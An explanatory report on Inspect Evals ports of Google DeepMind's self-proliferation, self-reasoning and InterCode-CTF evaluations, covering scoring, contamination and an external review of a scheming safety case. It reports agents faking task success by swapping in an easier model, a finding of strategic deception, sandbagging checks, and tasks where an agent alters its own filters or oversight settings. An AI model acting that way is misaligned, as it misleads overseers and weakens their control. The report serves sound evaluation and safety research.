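Inspect Evals credits the port to three GitHub accounts, XkunW, MariaIzobava and kohankhaki, and does not name their employers. XkunW is probably Marshall Wang, who wrote *Vector Inference*, the Vector Institute's program for running language models on computing clusters. The evidence linking the account to Wang is weak because it comes from Exceeds AI, a site that profiles programmers. A contribution from him would fit with the institute's part in founding Inspect Evals.

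### Whole tasks and separate milestones

Users of the port can give the agent the whole task (an end-to-end run) or test one milestone at a time, as Google DeepMind did.

Suppose that a task has five necessary steps and that a model has an 80% chance of completing each. If the steps are independent, its chance of completing the task is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33.

Of ten end-to-end runs, only about four would reach the last step and about three would succeed. Running each milestone ten times gives the tester ten attempts at every step, including the last.

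Milestones help more when success is rare. If the model has a 40% chance of passing each step, its chance of completing the whole task is only about 1%. Ten end-to-end runs would then all fail about 90% of the time, and about three quarters of the time none would reach the last step.

Another model might have an 80% chance of passing each of the first four steps and a 2.5% chance of passing the fifth. Its overall chance is also about 1%, so both models would probably score zero in ten end-to-end runs. But this model has only one weak step, and a tool that always solved that step would raise its overall chance to 41%. Milestone runs would show this difference, which is important in a test meant to give early warning.

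*Analyzing DeepMind's probabilistic methods*, an earlier post from the group behind Højmark and colleagues' paper, reports simulations that measured the benefit. For a two-step task with a 1-in-400 chance of success, the end-to-end estimate had 9.5 times the variance of the milestone estimate for roughly the same amount of computing. Most of the gain came from splitting the task in two, and eight milestones were nearly as good as sixteen.

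The multiplication is valid only if the agent has the same chance of completing a step in a milestone run as in a full run. Google DeepMind started later milestones from a human-written solution, but in a full run the agent has to continue from its own work, which may be poor. This difference affected the estimate for one task, which the model completed in 1% of full runs. The estimate was 4.3% when the second milestone started from a human solution to the first, and 0.1% when it started from the model's own, mostly poor, solutions.

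Steps are also not independent when they share a cause of failure, which is likely on the internet. Suppose an agent fails only when a website blocks it, which happens in one run out of five and ruins every step of that run. Each of the five milestones then has an 80% success rate when tested separately, and so does the whole task, but multiplying the five rates would give 33%.

The milestone estimate can also be much too low when a model can reach the answer another way. In a task about quantities of freon, GPT-4o gave the right final answer in 91% of end-to-end runs, while the milestone estimate was 56%. If a model completes a task even occasionally, end-to-end runs are therefore better evidence of what it can do. Milestones are most useful for finding out where a model fails.

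### The method that the port dropped

When an agent failed a milestone in all ten unguided runs, Google DeepMind used expert best-of-N, in which a human expert guides the model. A model with a 25% chance of success at a milestone would still fail ten times in a row about 6% of the time.

The port originally offered this method too. As an older page of Inspect Evals explains, the expert had 16 possible actions to choose from at each step, the same number as in the 2024 paper. The port recorded the expert's help in bits, a unit of information:

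help = log₂(i(i + 1)),

where i is the position of the chosen action in the ranked list. Choosing the top action counts as 1 bit of help, the second as about 2.6 bits and the sixteenth as about 8.1. A low total was meant to show that the model was close to having the ability.

The port no longer includes expert best-of-N. According to Inspect Evals, the maintainers removed it because it was broken, but they do not explain what was wrong. Anyone who wants to repair it can find the old code in the project's history. The summary at the top of the page still lists it as a supported mode, so a user who reads only the summary will expect it to work.

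This is a small loss because the method greatly underestimates success. In the simplest task Højmark's group tried, repeatedly doubling a number, GPT-3.5 Turbo succeeded in 96% of runs, but the expert best-of-N estimate was 0.4%. The result also depends heavily on who the expert is, which other groups can't reproduce from the code in a repository.

The group proposed an alternative, the Expert Completion Ratio, in which an expert counts how many of the generated actions would make progress and uses that fraction as the success rate for the step. This gave 98% on the doubling task. It was less accurate on the freon task, giving 24% against a measured 58%, and it still requires an expert at every step. Without either method, a user who sees ten failures has to read the logs to find out whether the model came close.

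### What a user must supply

The Install model task requires a machine in Google's cloud and an access token for Hugging Face, a site that distributes open models. The Distillation task requires a Hugging Face token and a Google API key. The tasks also have their own setup instructions for milestone runs.

Setup mistakes can look like a model's failures. For the Install model task, the user enters the name and zone of each cloud machine. If the user enters two names and two zones, the software runs all four combinations instead of matching each name to its zone. With one machine in each zone, two of those runs would send the agent to a machine that does not exist.

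The user also has to make sure the cloud machine is clean before each attempt. Inspect can replace a local container automatically, but if one agent installs a model on a rented machine, the next agent may find it there and get credit for work it did not do.

The Email setup task always requires a web browser. For the other nine tasks, the contributors list 32 milestones that an agent can complete with only a terminal. The list leaves out, for example, the second milestone of Build product, which is to sign up for Spoonacular, an online recipe service. Even without a browser, an agent can still reach the internet through terminal commands.

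Two users who run the same code may still run different tests, because the websites involved can change. An email provider can make the task harder by redesigning its sign-up page or asking for a phone number. If a newer model then scores lower than an older one, the tester cannot tell from the scores whether the model or the website caused the drop.

### Human approval

By default, a person has to approve every command or browser action before the software carries it out. The contributors warn that the agent might otherwise, for example, spam people from a real email account, download content from malicious websites or delete files irreversibly. These risks exist because the agent has unrestricted access to the web and local files, unlike a CTF agent, whose mistakes damage a container.

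Users who are confident in a model can automatically approve some tools, such as the terminal, and keep reviewing the rest. That confidence is hard to have in a new model, because the test is meant to find out what the model can do. A tester might reasonably trust a model's behaviour without knowing its abilities, but that trust has to come from other tests.

A person who watches every step in order to approve it can also notice false successes. Pan and colleagues quote OpenAI's report on a similar set of tasks, in which models appeared to pass but had left major parts undone. In several runs, the model had used an easier model in place of Mistral 7B. OpenAI discovered this by reading the logs of all the successful runs.

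The main drawback is the time this takes. Suppose that an agent takes 50 actions per run and that a person needs 30 seconds to check each one. Ten attempts at all ten tasks would then require 5,000 checks, or about 42 hours of work per model. The Vector Institute tested 11 models on 16 benchmarks in its *State of Evaluation Study*. Checking the self-proliferation tasks alone for that many models would take one person more than 11 weeks of full-time work.

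Testers may therefore run each task only once, as the example commands in the port's documentation do, but scores from single runs can be unreliable. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of programming problems, using three models and two scaffolds. When they scored a model on one run per problem, the result varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they used. SWE-bench Verified has hundreds of problems, whereas in a suite of ten tasks, one changed result moves the score by 10 percentage points.

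Human approval also makes results depend on the operator. A cautious person may refuse to let the agent enter details on an unfamiliar website, while another lets it continue and records a success. A refusal can also help the agent by stopping a mistake, which is a problem in a test of what an agent can do without human help. The UK AI Security Institute noted in its account of a joint exercise on testing agents that small changes in method had greatly affected the results of earlier exercises. Written rules for when to refuse an action would make operators more consistent, and so would publishing the number of refusals with the score.

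The port's documentation contains no scores for any model. This could be because the runs take work to set up and supervise, because people kept their results private, or because the contributors never meant to publish any. Without scores, outsiders cannot tell whether the port gives results similar to Google DeepMind's or whether anyone has completed all ten tasks with it.

### Replacing the internet with a simulation

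For ethical reasons, Pan and colleagues used their simplified local service instead of a real cloud company, and this avoided most of these problems. Its 189 lines of code imitate Google's procedure for logging in and requesting a machine. Nobody had to approve the agents' actions, and each run was limited to 40 minutes or two hours, depending on the model's size. The researchers reset the containers between runs, so every attempt started from the same state.

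The imitation service is less realistic than a real company. It accepts the agent's credentials and provides a machine, while a real company might ask for payment, check the customer's identity or suspend an account for unusual activity. An agent that succeeds in the simulation might therefore fail with a real company.

The machine-learning tasks and much of the work of installing models and agents mostly test technical skill, so a developer could supply the models and data in a container and lose little realism. Much of the difficulty in Email setup and Celebrity endorsement probably comes from dealing with companies and people who do not have to cooperate, and a simulation would have to imitate them convincingly. For a realistic result on those two tasks, a tester still needs the real internet and someone to supervise the agent.

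## Do self-reasoning tasks written for Gemini work on other models?

The self-reasoning port can test models from any company. In 2025 an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model solved as many of its hard tasks as a Gemini model did. But these tasks are more specific to one developer's models than the hacking and self-proliferation tasks are. Any model can be given the same vulnerable server to attack, but self-reasoning tasks are about the model's own situation, and Google DeepMind simulated Gemini's. Another company's model may therefore fail only because it misread an unfamiliar setting.

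### What the 11 tasks test

The agent gets ordinary work, such as arithmetic problems to solve with a calculator tool. The tasks test whether the model notices, and acts on, a fact about the agent's own configuration that affects whether it can do the work. In Max Tokens, for example, the work requires long outputs, but the agent's settings allow only very short ones. Judging by their names, other tasks concern conversation length, the folders the agent may use, content filters and how often someone oversees the agent.

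According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the tasks test whether a model can reason about itself as a deployed agent and act in service of a goal. The company cares about this ability because it expects a misaligned model to need it to sabotage code, research or people's decisions.

The tasks come in easy and hard versions. In an easier version of Max Tokens, the instructions state what the agent has to change, so a model that fails probably has trouble with the technical work. A model that passes the easy version but fails the hard one can make the change but did not infer that it was needed. If the other tasks follow the same design, comparing a model's scores on the two versions is more informative than looking at either score alone.

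The port keeps the 2024 name, self-reasoning, while Google DeepMind now uses the term situational awareness. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2024 work as connecting a model's knowledge of itself to action towards a goal, which also fits the newer tasks. The company's use of the results has changed more clearly. In 2024 it was looking for early signs of danger, but in 2025 it used the models' failures on the tasks as evidence that they were safe, which requires a much better test.

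### An imitation of a Gemini deployment

Every task comes with files that imitate a simple deployment, including the program that supposedly runs the agent. The default agent is again ReAct, with additions for each task and a limit of 80 messages, compared with 50 in the CTF port. Depending on the task, the scorer checks whether the agent changed its configuration correctly or whether it finished the work.

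The tasks can run in Docker, the usual container software, or in Kubernetes, which manages containers across many machines. Kubernetes users have to install Inspect's Kubernetes extension from GitHub because the packaged release lacks two changes the tasks need.

The contributors warn that the simulated files are tailored to Gemini and that adapting them to all models is future work. They don't list what is specific to Gemini, so users have to read the files to find out. If a settings file refers to a Google service, for example, Anthropic's Claude could reasonably conclude that the file belongs to another system and leave it alone. The scorer would record a failure, even though Claude had understood its situation better than the test allowed for.

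The Turn Off Filters task has a known incompatibility with OpenAI's reasoning models. By default, the port censors the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. OpenAI's models return this reasoning in encrypted form, and the scaffold has to send it back unchanged, so Inspect Evals tells users to switch the censorship off for these models.

This keeps the task running, but OpenAI's models then take a slightly different test, because only their reasoning stays intact. Nobody has published a measurement of how much this matters. The default makes sense for a company that tests its own model and can read everything the model writes. An outsider who uses a model through a paid service may not have that access, and other companies could adopt similar restrictions.

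### Scores for three models

Unlike the other two ports, this one comes with published scores:

| Model | Developer | Easy tasks solved | Hard tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (preview) | Google | 10 of 11 | 3 of 11 |
| o4-mini | OpenAI | 8 of 11 | 3 of 11 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 10 of 11 | 3 of 11 |

Claude's result is the best evidence that the tasks work on non-Google models. Claude would have been unlikely to solve ten easy tasks if the Gemini-specific files badly confused other models. o4-mini did slightly worse, possibly because of the files, its treatment of encrypted reasoning, weaker agent skills or chance. A simple statistical test suggests that two equally able models would differ by at least two tasks in over half of such comparisons, assuming the tasks were independent.

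The equal scores on the hard tasks are more difficult to interpret because the table does not show which three tasks each model solved. If all three models solved the same tasks, that would suggest those tasks are easier than the others. If they solved different tasks, the files could be helping Gemini on some and hurting it on others without changing its total.

The number of attempts is also missing from the table. Google DeepMind's 2025 paper used 50 attempts at each difficulty level and counted a task as solved after one success, according to Inspect Evals. The port defaults to ten attempts to save computing costs. With the formula from the CTF suite, a model that succeeds 3% of the time has this chance of at least one success:

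50 attempts: 1 − 0.97^50 ≈ 0.78

10 attempts: 1 − 0.97^10 ≈ 0.26

If the model had that 3% chance on all 11 tasks, it would solve between eight and nine of them on average with 50 attempts per task, but only about three with ten. As with the CTF suite, the total alone does not show how reliable a model is. A new score should be based on 50 attempts per task to be comparable with those in the 2025 paper.

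They should also check two other settings. The port lets users choose how many successes a task requires, but the documentation's list of settings omits this option and its default. The message limit has different names in that list and in the example command, so a user who copies the example should confirm in the log that the limit changed.

### Newer Gemini models

The three models in the table are from the first half of 2025. Google DeepMind has continued to run the suite on its own models. In November 2025, it reported that Gemini 3 Pro had solved 3 of 11 situational-awareness challenges, with 50 attempts at each. It tested an earlier version of the model, which it considered similar enough to the final one. Gemini 3 Pro did about as well overall as the Gemini 2.5 models, but notably better on the Read Logs and Approved Directories tasks.

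This is the same total as in the port's table, but the two results are only loosely comparable. The company's scaffold makes the model summarise what it has observed and check its plan before each action, and it gives the model up to five tries to correct a badly formed request. Models may perform worse with the port's simpler agent. The report also doesn't define when a situational-awareness challenge counts as solved, though it does for the hacking challenges.

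A model can also fail a task because it is thinking about its situation, and the test would still count that failure as a lack of situational awareness. In the easier version of Max Tokens, Gemini 3 Pro wrote that it was probably being tested on its ability to modify its own environment. In a task with a faulty calculator, it considered repairing the tool, but then reasoned that a strange tool in this kind of environment is usually there on purpose and that it should keep using it. A model that reasons this way will fail the task.

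Google DeepMind checked for sandbagging (deliberately performing badly to avoid seeming dangerous) and found no examples. The check relies on the model's written reasoning, so it could miss a model that decided to fail without writing that down. The company found almost all the reasoning comprehensible and believes it reflects how the model reaches its answers on tasks that need reasoning.

A clearer change came with the next version in February 2026. Its model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), reports success rates of almost 100% on three challenges that no earlier model could solve consistently. They concern output length, context size (how much text a model can process at once) and the frequency of oversight. The company tested the model in Deep Think, a mode that uses more computing power for reasoning. Results on the other challenges were inconsistent, so the company concluded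 that the model had not reached its alert threshold for misalignment.

The tasks had been public for about ten months by then, and the model card does not discuss contamination. The uneven results are some evidence against it. Google DeepMind released the 11 tasks together, so a model that had memorised them should have improved on more than three, though it might have learned only some of them. The gain is easiest to explain as a real improvement, helped by the extra reasoning.

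The card gives no total out of 11 and no alert threshold, so outsiders cannot tell how close the model came to the threshold. In *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, the blogger thezvi complained that the company had reported impressive gains on misalignment tests without details. In late July 2026, Google DeepMind's safety page still listed a full safety report only for Gemini 3 Pro. Google DeepMind (2026) states in a model card from late August that neither Gemini 3.1 Pro nor Gemini 3.7 Flash had reached any of the framework's capability levels.

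The results now have formal consequences. When Gemini 3 Pro came out, Google DeepMind called this part of its testing exploratory and had no explicit criteria for accepting the risk. In April, version 3.1 of the company's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) made it a "tracked capability level". A model reaches this level if it has enough situational awareness and stealth (the ability to get around basic oversight) that, without further safeguards, the company cannot rule out that the model would significantly undermine human control.

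From then on, the company periodically assesses the risk of misalignment, including the risk from its own employees' use of the model. If the risk is unacceptable, it adds safeguards, such as monitoring the model's reasoning. The definition matches, nearly word for word, the company's earlier definition of a critical level, the more serious category. A tracked level indicates significant rather than severe harm, and the company requires a full safety case only at a critical level.

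### Using failed tests to argue for safety

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind's 2025 paper makes one for using Gemini 2.5 Pro inside the company. It argues that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. The argument has two steps:

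1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both basic situational awareness and the stealth of a top human.
2. The model lacks at least one of these.

If both statements are true, the conclusion follows, and the company doesn't have to prove that the model has good intentions, which is harder. The 11 tasks also matter a lot, because if they show that the model lacks basic situational awareness, the argument succeeds even when the separate evidence on stealth is poor.

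Google DeepMind later relied on the same reasoning for Gemini 3 Pro. Outside testers found that the model had a substantial tendency to deceive strategically in limited circumstances. The company weighed the model's low scores on the suite against this finding and replied that severe harm was very unlikely because the model was not capable enough of stealth or situational awareness.

### What the external reviewers found

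Six reviewers examined the 2025 safety case, each working about one day a week for three months. They came from SaferAI, an Arcadia Impact taskforce and City St George's, University of London. Arcadia Impact also maintains Inspect Evals. Google DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review began and had a chance to comment on a draft. The reviewers' list of steps does not include running the tasks.

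The reviewers separated two claims that low scores might support. They found moderate evidence for the narrow claim that current models do not reliably show the particular behaviours the suite measures. They found only weak evidence for the broader claim that the models lack the basic situational awareness that would matter in a real deployment. They reached the same two verdicts on the stealth tests.

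Their method was to ask how much more likely the results would be if a claim were true than if it were false. They declined to publish numbers because the estimates would be too subjective, but an invented example shows how the method works. Suppose that a model without situational awareness fails a task 95% of the time. A model that has it might still fail 80% of the time, because it gives up early or uses its tools badly. One failure then favours the safe explanation by a factor of only

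0.95 / 0.80 ≈ 1.19.

Eleven independent failures would multiply this to about 6.6, which is fairly good evidence. Three would give only about 1.7.

Barrett and colleagues found that nine of the 11 tasks follow the same pattern, in which the model has to infer that it cannot finish its work unless its configuration changes. The other two involve repairing a tool and finding information in logs. The reviewers therefore count about three distinct tests rather than 11, which is one of their main objections. A model that does badly on the common pattern will fail most of the suite for a single reason.

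They also object that the suite covers only part of what Google DeepMind means by situational awareness. The company's definition includes knowing facts about language models and deployments, using those facts to reach a goal, and looking for new information. The tasks mostly test the second, in a single session on a Linux machine. A deployed agent might instead build up knowledge of its situation over many sessions or receive it from users. For example, an employee who pastes internal security documents into a prompt gives the model information that the safety case assumes it would have to discover.

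Google DeepMind had already acknowledged many of the problems. Of the 20 doubts in the reviewers' list, which covers the whole safety case, ten carry a note that the company had raised them itself. The main doubts about the situational-awareness tests divide as follows:

| Doubt | Who raised it |
|---|---|
| The tasks may be too hard or too specific to show a general lack of ability | Google DeepMind |
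| Better scaffolds may raise scores later | Google DeepMind |
| The model may recognise the test or fail it on purpose | Google DeepMind |
| Most of the tasks repeat one pattern | The reviewers |
| Single sessions miss knowledge that builds up over time | The reviewers |
| A model may fail because it lacks persistence or skill with tools | The reviewers |
| The pass rate that counts as dangerous is arbitrary | The reviewers |

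The reviewers object that the company named the first three but still expected the safety case to hold for the near future, without estimating the remaining risk or explaining why it was acceptable. The checks for sandbagging in the Gemini 3 Pro report partly address the third, at least for that model.

Some of the criticism depends on what the safety case was for. The reviewers applied the standards of industries such as aviation, where engineers must show extremely low failure rates, and they argue that tests of a model's outward behaviour cannot give that much assurance. They admit they could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or meant it as research. For a research paper, weak support for the broader claim would be an ordinary limitation. Google DeepMind's later reply to the deception finding makes the stricter standard easier to defend, because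 by then the company was using the safety case's reasoning to judge the risk from a released model.

The first step of the argument also has problems that better tasks would not fix. The reviewers point to the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when a faulty software update disrupted 8.5 million Windows computers. It required no stealth, because the update went out through a trusted channel and the ordinary checks failed. The outage is an imperfect example because it was an accident, while the safety case is about deliberate scheming. But it shows that a misaligned model with the right permissions might be able to do enormous damage with a single accepted change.

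The reviewers also called the evaluations thoughtful, commended the decision to release them openly, and considered the safety case unusually explicit about its structure and possible weaknesses. They thought the gaps reflected the state of the whole field, and that other leading AI companies should publish their safety cases too. Their review was possible only because Google DeepMind had published its safety case.

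They suggest adding tasks to the suite in which the model's awareness comes from the prompt, from stored memory or from several sessions. These tasks might also be easier to use on other companies' models, because they would depend less on a single imitation of Gemini's configuration files.

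## Can scores from a port be compared with the original results?

A score from a port is usually only a rough guide to what the original test would have shown. The port may contain different tasks, use a better agent or count attempts differently, and the model originally tested may no longer be available. InterCode-CTF, a set of 100 hacking challenges, is a good case for measuring these effects because several groups have published scores on it. Google DeepMind used the set in its 2024 paper alongside 13 challenges of its own. It did not write InterCode-CTF, although the Inspect Evals port has Google DeepMind's initials in its name.

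John Yang and colleagues built the set in 2023 from picoCTF, a high-school-level practice site. The challenges cover cryptography, forensics, flaws in websites and programs, general computer skills and reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code. The agent usually examines files in a single container, but some challenges also depend on outside websites.

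### Which tasks are in the test?

Those websites are the main reason groups have dropped tasks. Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 1.0 Ultra solved 24 of 81 tasks. According to Inspect Evals, Google DeepMind's paper mentions 19 excluded tasks in the main text but lists 26 in an appendix, which would leave only 74 tasks. Palisade Research, a group that studies hacking by AI models, used 85 tasks in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024).

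| Version | Tasks left out | Tasks remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Original benchmark | 0 | 100 |
| Palisade Research | 15 | 85 |
| Google DeepMind, main text | 19 | 81 |
| Inspect Evals | 22 | 78 |
| Google DeepMind, appendix | 26 | 74 |

Google DeepMind's appendix and the port share 19 exclusions, all of them tasks that need the internet. These are probably the 19 exclusions in Google DeepMind's main text, since removing them leaves 81 tasks. The appendix also excludes seven tasks that don't need the internet. One of them, Task 90, is identical to Task 5, so Google DeepMind may have removed it as a duplicate, but the other six are harder to explain. The port also excludes three internet tasks that Google DeepMind kept.

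Palisade excluded 12 tasks because the internet resources they needed were unavailable. It also excluded Tasks 55 and 56, which require a model that can see images, and Task 59, whose flag no longer matches the website it came from. Turtayev and colleagues state that Google DeepMind excluded these 15 tasks and seven more. That would leave 78 tasks, which matches neither of Google DeepMind's totals. The 12 internet tasks and the seven additional tasks are exactly the 19 that Google DeepMind and the port both exclude. The statement therefore seems right about the internet tasks but wrong about Tasks 55, 56 and 59, which are not on the list that Inspect Evals reconstructs.

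The port still includes those three tasks, and its documentation mentions no repairs to them. If an agent with a terminal cannot solve them, the highest possible score on the port is 75 of 78, or 96%, and a model that scores 94% has solved almost all the solvable tasks.

The sandbox can also affect whether a task is solvable. Palisade's agent solved Task 1, which the port leaves out because the task needs internet access. Even a task included in two versions may differ between them. Palisade corrected the flag format in Task 15, so a right answer could be marked wrong in a version without the correction.

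### How much the task set changes the score

The same 24 solved tasks give three different scores:

24 / 100 = 24.0%

24 / 81 ≈ 29.6%

24 / 74 ≈ 32.4%

To compare Gemini 1.0 Ultra with a model tested on the port, a reader needs Gemini's score on the port's 78 tasks. Without knowing which 24 tasks Gemini solved, the reader can only calculate a range. If Google DeepMind used 81 tasks, the port contains all but three of them, and Gemini would have solved between 21 and 24 of the 78 (27% to 31%). If Google DeepMind used the 74 tasks implied by the appendix, the port also has seven tasks that Gemini never attempted, and Gemini could have solved up to 31 of the 78 (40%).

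This uncertainty is small compared with the gap between Gemini and recent models, but it can matter when two results are closer. Palisade compares its 95% with the 72% of EnIGMA, an earlier hacking agent, but EnIGMA's score covers all 100 tasks, while Palisade's excludes 15. If those 15 counted as failures, Palisade's score would be 81%, and its lead would shrink from 23 percentage points to nine. The original comparison is unfair to EnIGMA, though counting all 15 as failures would be somewhat unfair to Palisade, because some of those tasks had become impossible.

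Google's own figures for Gemini 1.0 Ultra are also inconsistent. The Gemma 2 report lists the model's InterCode score as 37%, but 24 solved tasks would equal 37% only if the set had about 65 tasks. Google must have changed more than the list of exclusions discussed here. It may have improved the agent or rerun the test.

### Better agents raised scores much more

Palisade began with a simple agent that could take ten actions per task. It saw only its last five actions and the first 500 characters of each result. With one attempt per task, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 26 of 85 tasks, or 31%, about the same as Gemini 1.0 Ultra's published score. With ten attempts per task, it solved 43.

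The group then let the agent see its full history and gave it more software and a more reliable format for issuing commands. It also made the model write down its reasoning before each action, as the port's ReAct agent does, and later added a single planning step before the twelfth turn. The best version used GPT-4o to act and o1-preview, a stronger reasoning model, to plan. It solved 81 of 85 tasks, counting a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeded.

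The group then changed one part of the best agent at a time to see which parts mattered, a method called ablation:

| Change to the best agent | Tasks solved, of 85 |
|---|---|
| No change | 81 |
| GPT-4o plans instead of o1-preview | 79 |
| No planning step | 78 |
| Commands time out after 10 seconds instead of 5 minutes | 78 |
| No additional software | 78 |
| 10 turns instead of 30 | 77 |
| Original command format | 73 |
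| GPT-4o-mini acts instead of GPT-4o | 71 |

Changing the command format made nearly as much difference as switching to a much smaller model. A paper may not mention such details, and a port can easily change them. The differences of two to four tasks could be chance.

The second row of the table gives the clearest evidence that elicitation affects scores, because the model was GPT-4o throughout. It solved 26 of the 85 tasks (31%) with the first agent and one attempt, and 79 (93%) with the improved agent and five attempts. Extra attempts explain only part of the rise, since the first agent solved only 43 tasks with ten attempts.

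A weak agent can also rank models in the wrong order. With the first agent and one attempt, the older GPT-4 solved 40 tasks and GPT-4o solved 26. A tester who stopped there might have concluded that OpenAI's newer model was worse at hacking.

Turtayev and colleagues conclude that earlier studies did not bring out the full abilities of the models they tested. Their evidence is convincing for GPT-4o, but they did not test Gemini 1.0, which is older. Part of the gap between 24 of 81 and 81 of 85 may therefore be due to GPT-4o being a better model. Their result shows that a model can score about 30% even when it can solve nearly every task, but it does not show that this was true of Gemini 1.0.

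Google DeepMind has changed its own agent too. According to *Gemini* (2023), the technical report on the Gemini 1.0 models, it gave those models a Bash shell, a standard command line. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes an agent that could also run Python scripts, and reports that InterCode had become too easy to be very informative about progress. The port offers both Bash and Python, so it is closer to Google DeepMind's later tests than to the ones it is named after.

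### Did the models remember the flags?

The port of Google DeepMind's in-house suite hides its flags in container images, but InterCode's correct answers are in a public file on GitHub, so a model may have seen them in training. Palisade began to suspect this when an agent based on the older GPT-3.5 Turbo got stuck and submitted flags that belonged to other tasks.

To test for contamination, the group told an agent to submit flags without solving the tasks, and gave it up to 12 turns for each. The agent found nine correct flags, seven of them within one or two turns, which the group took to mean that those seven tasks were straightforward. The nine include Tasks 5 and 90, which are identical, so the agent solved or remembered at most eight different tasks.

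These nine tasks cannot explain Palisade's high score. Without them, the best agent would still have solved at least 72 of 76 tasks, or 95%. But the test only detects flags that a model can produce on demand. People often post solutions to public hacking competitions, and a model could have learned a task's method from them without memorizing the flag.

In Task 16, the agent looked for information at a website address that belongs to Task 54, and it found Task 54's flag there. It could hardly have got that address by working on Task 16, so it probably remembered it from training. Turtayev and colleagues think OpenAI's training data contained part of the benchmark, though they could not confirm it. They say this may be why GPT models started with higher scores than Gemini. If so, contamination also affects comparisons between companies, because a gap in scores could reflect what each company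 collected from the web.

### Attempts, prompts and token budgets

Several governments' AI institutes jointly ran a larger study of the same tasks. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of two open models on 79 InterCode tasks, another version of the set. The testers made ten attempts at each task and then varied one setting at a time.

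Chance had a large effect on the results. Over ten attempts at each of the 79 tasks, one model had both successes and failures on 45 tasks, and the other did on 39. Counting a task as solved after one success, rather than averaging all ten attempts, therefore changes the score on about half of the tasks.

Changing the prompt mattered less. Two versions that asked for more explicit reasoning lowered average scores by 1 to 6 percentage points, but the statistical analysis found no significant effect. Raising the limit on tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, hardly helped either. Doubling the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million per attempt added almost nothing on InterCode, where both models had stopped making much progress before 1 million.

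Failures in the sandbox are a more worrying explanation for low scores. Seah and colleagues used a language model to scan the transcripts, and it flagged failed attempts to reach the internet in almost all of the roughly 40 hardest tasks. It flagged missing programs about as often, usually in the same runs. The agents may have been trying to download tools that the container lacked. The scan does not show that these problems caused the agents to fail the tasks, since an agent that is already stuck may try anything. But a container with more software could make some of these tasks easier.

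Token budgets affect scores more on harder tests than on InterCode, where the effect is small. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at UK AISI studied this in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, using seven benchmarks and 12 models. Only two of the models took all seven benchmarks. In the main experiment, six models from OpenAI and Anthropic attempted five benchmarks that don't involve hacking, all using the same ReAct agent in Inspect.

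Each model made ten attempts at every task and could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. In five attempts, the software showed whether each answer was correct, and in the other five it only confirmed that the answer was saved. When the conversation grew too long, a summary replaced the earlier part so that the model could continue.

The researchers compared the results at these large budgets with the results at the budgets that other published evaluations typically use:

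| Benchmark | Typical budget, in tokens | Budget tested, in tokens | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |

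The two large gains varied widely between models. The FrontierMath gain of 11.7 points is also based on only 12 tasks, so it amounts to fewer than two additional tasks solved on average. On HealthBench, a budget hundreds of times larger barely changed the scores, so a small budget is not always a problem.

AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary for a wider audience, reports a gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. The paper reports much smaller gains because it measures them from the top of the range of typical budgets, which is already 7.3 million or 16 million tokens. Both figures can be right, but the 25% gain applies only to testers who would otherwise have stopped at 1 million.

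Scores also depend on how many submissions a test allows. Across the five benchmarks, allowing more than one submission raised scores by 6 to 17 points over the first answer alone. The InterCode port allows three wrong submissions by default, so its scores may be higher than those from a test that accepts only one submission. McFadyen and colleagues did not measure this effect on hacking tasks.

Larger budgets did help on the other two hacking benchmarks, a set of 71 CTF tasks and a simulated network attack with 32 steps. On the CTF tasks, all ten models tested were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. AISI reports that about 8% of the tasks needed at least 10 million. InterCode probably shows no such gain because its tasks are short, and a model that can solve one does so quickly.

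Small budgets also hide some of the progress between models, because newer models make better use of additional tokens. AISI estimates how long a hacking task can be, measured by the time a skilled person would need, before a model's success rate drops below 80%. For the best recent models, that length is about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The trend across the past year's models was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. A port that keeps an old token limit so that its scores stay comparable may therefore understate how much newer models have improved.

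McFadyen and colleagues recommend that testers report scores over a range of budgets and compare generations of models at the same budgets. A port's maintainers could do this and include the original limit in that range. The InterCode port has a default limit of 50 messages, but the number of tokens in 50 messages varies, so users would have to record both messages and tokens.

### The 2026 scores and the retired models

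In February 2026 the maintainers of Inspect Evals ran the InterCode port on three recent models, with one attempt at each of the 78 tasks:

| Model | Developer | Score | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 93.6% | 73 |
| GPT-5.1 | OpenAI | 89.7% | 70 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | Google | Unfinished | Unknown |

The difference between Claude and GPT-5.1 is three tasks, which could easily be chance. Gemini completed 42 tasks, but many of the remaining tasks were still running after more than 40 minutes each, so the maintainers left Gemini out. The port therefore has no published score for a Google DeepMind model.

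Claude's 93.6% is probably a stronger result than the 95% that Palisade reached in 2024, because Claude had one attempt at each task and Palisade's agent had five. The task sets were different, though, so it is hard to be certain.

The gap is larger in the comparison with 2024. Claude solved 73 tasks on a set where Gemini 1.0 Ultra would have solved at most 31. Differences in the task set cannot explain a gap that large, but a better model, a better agent and contamination could all have contributed.

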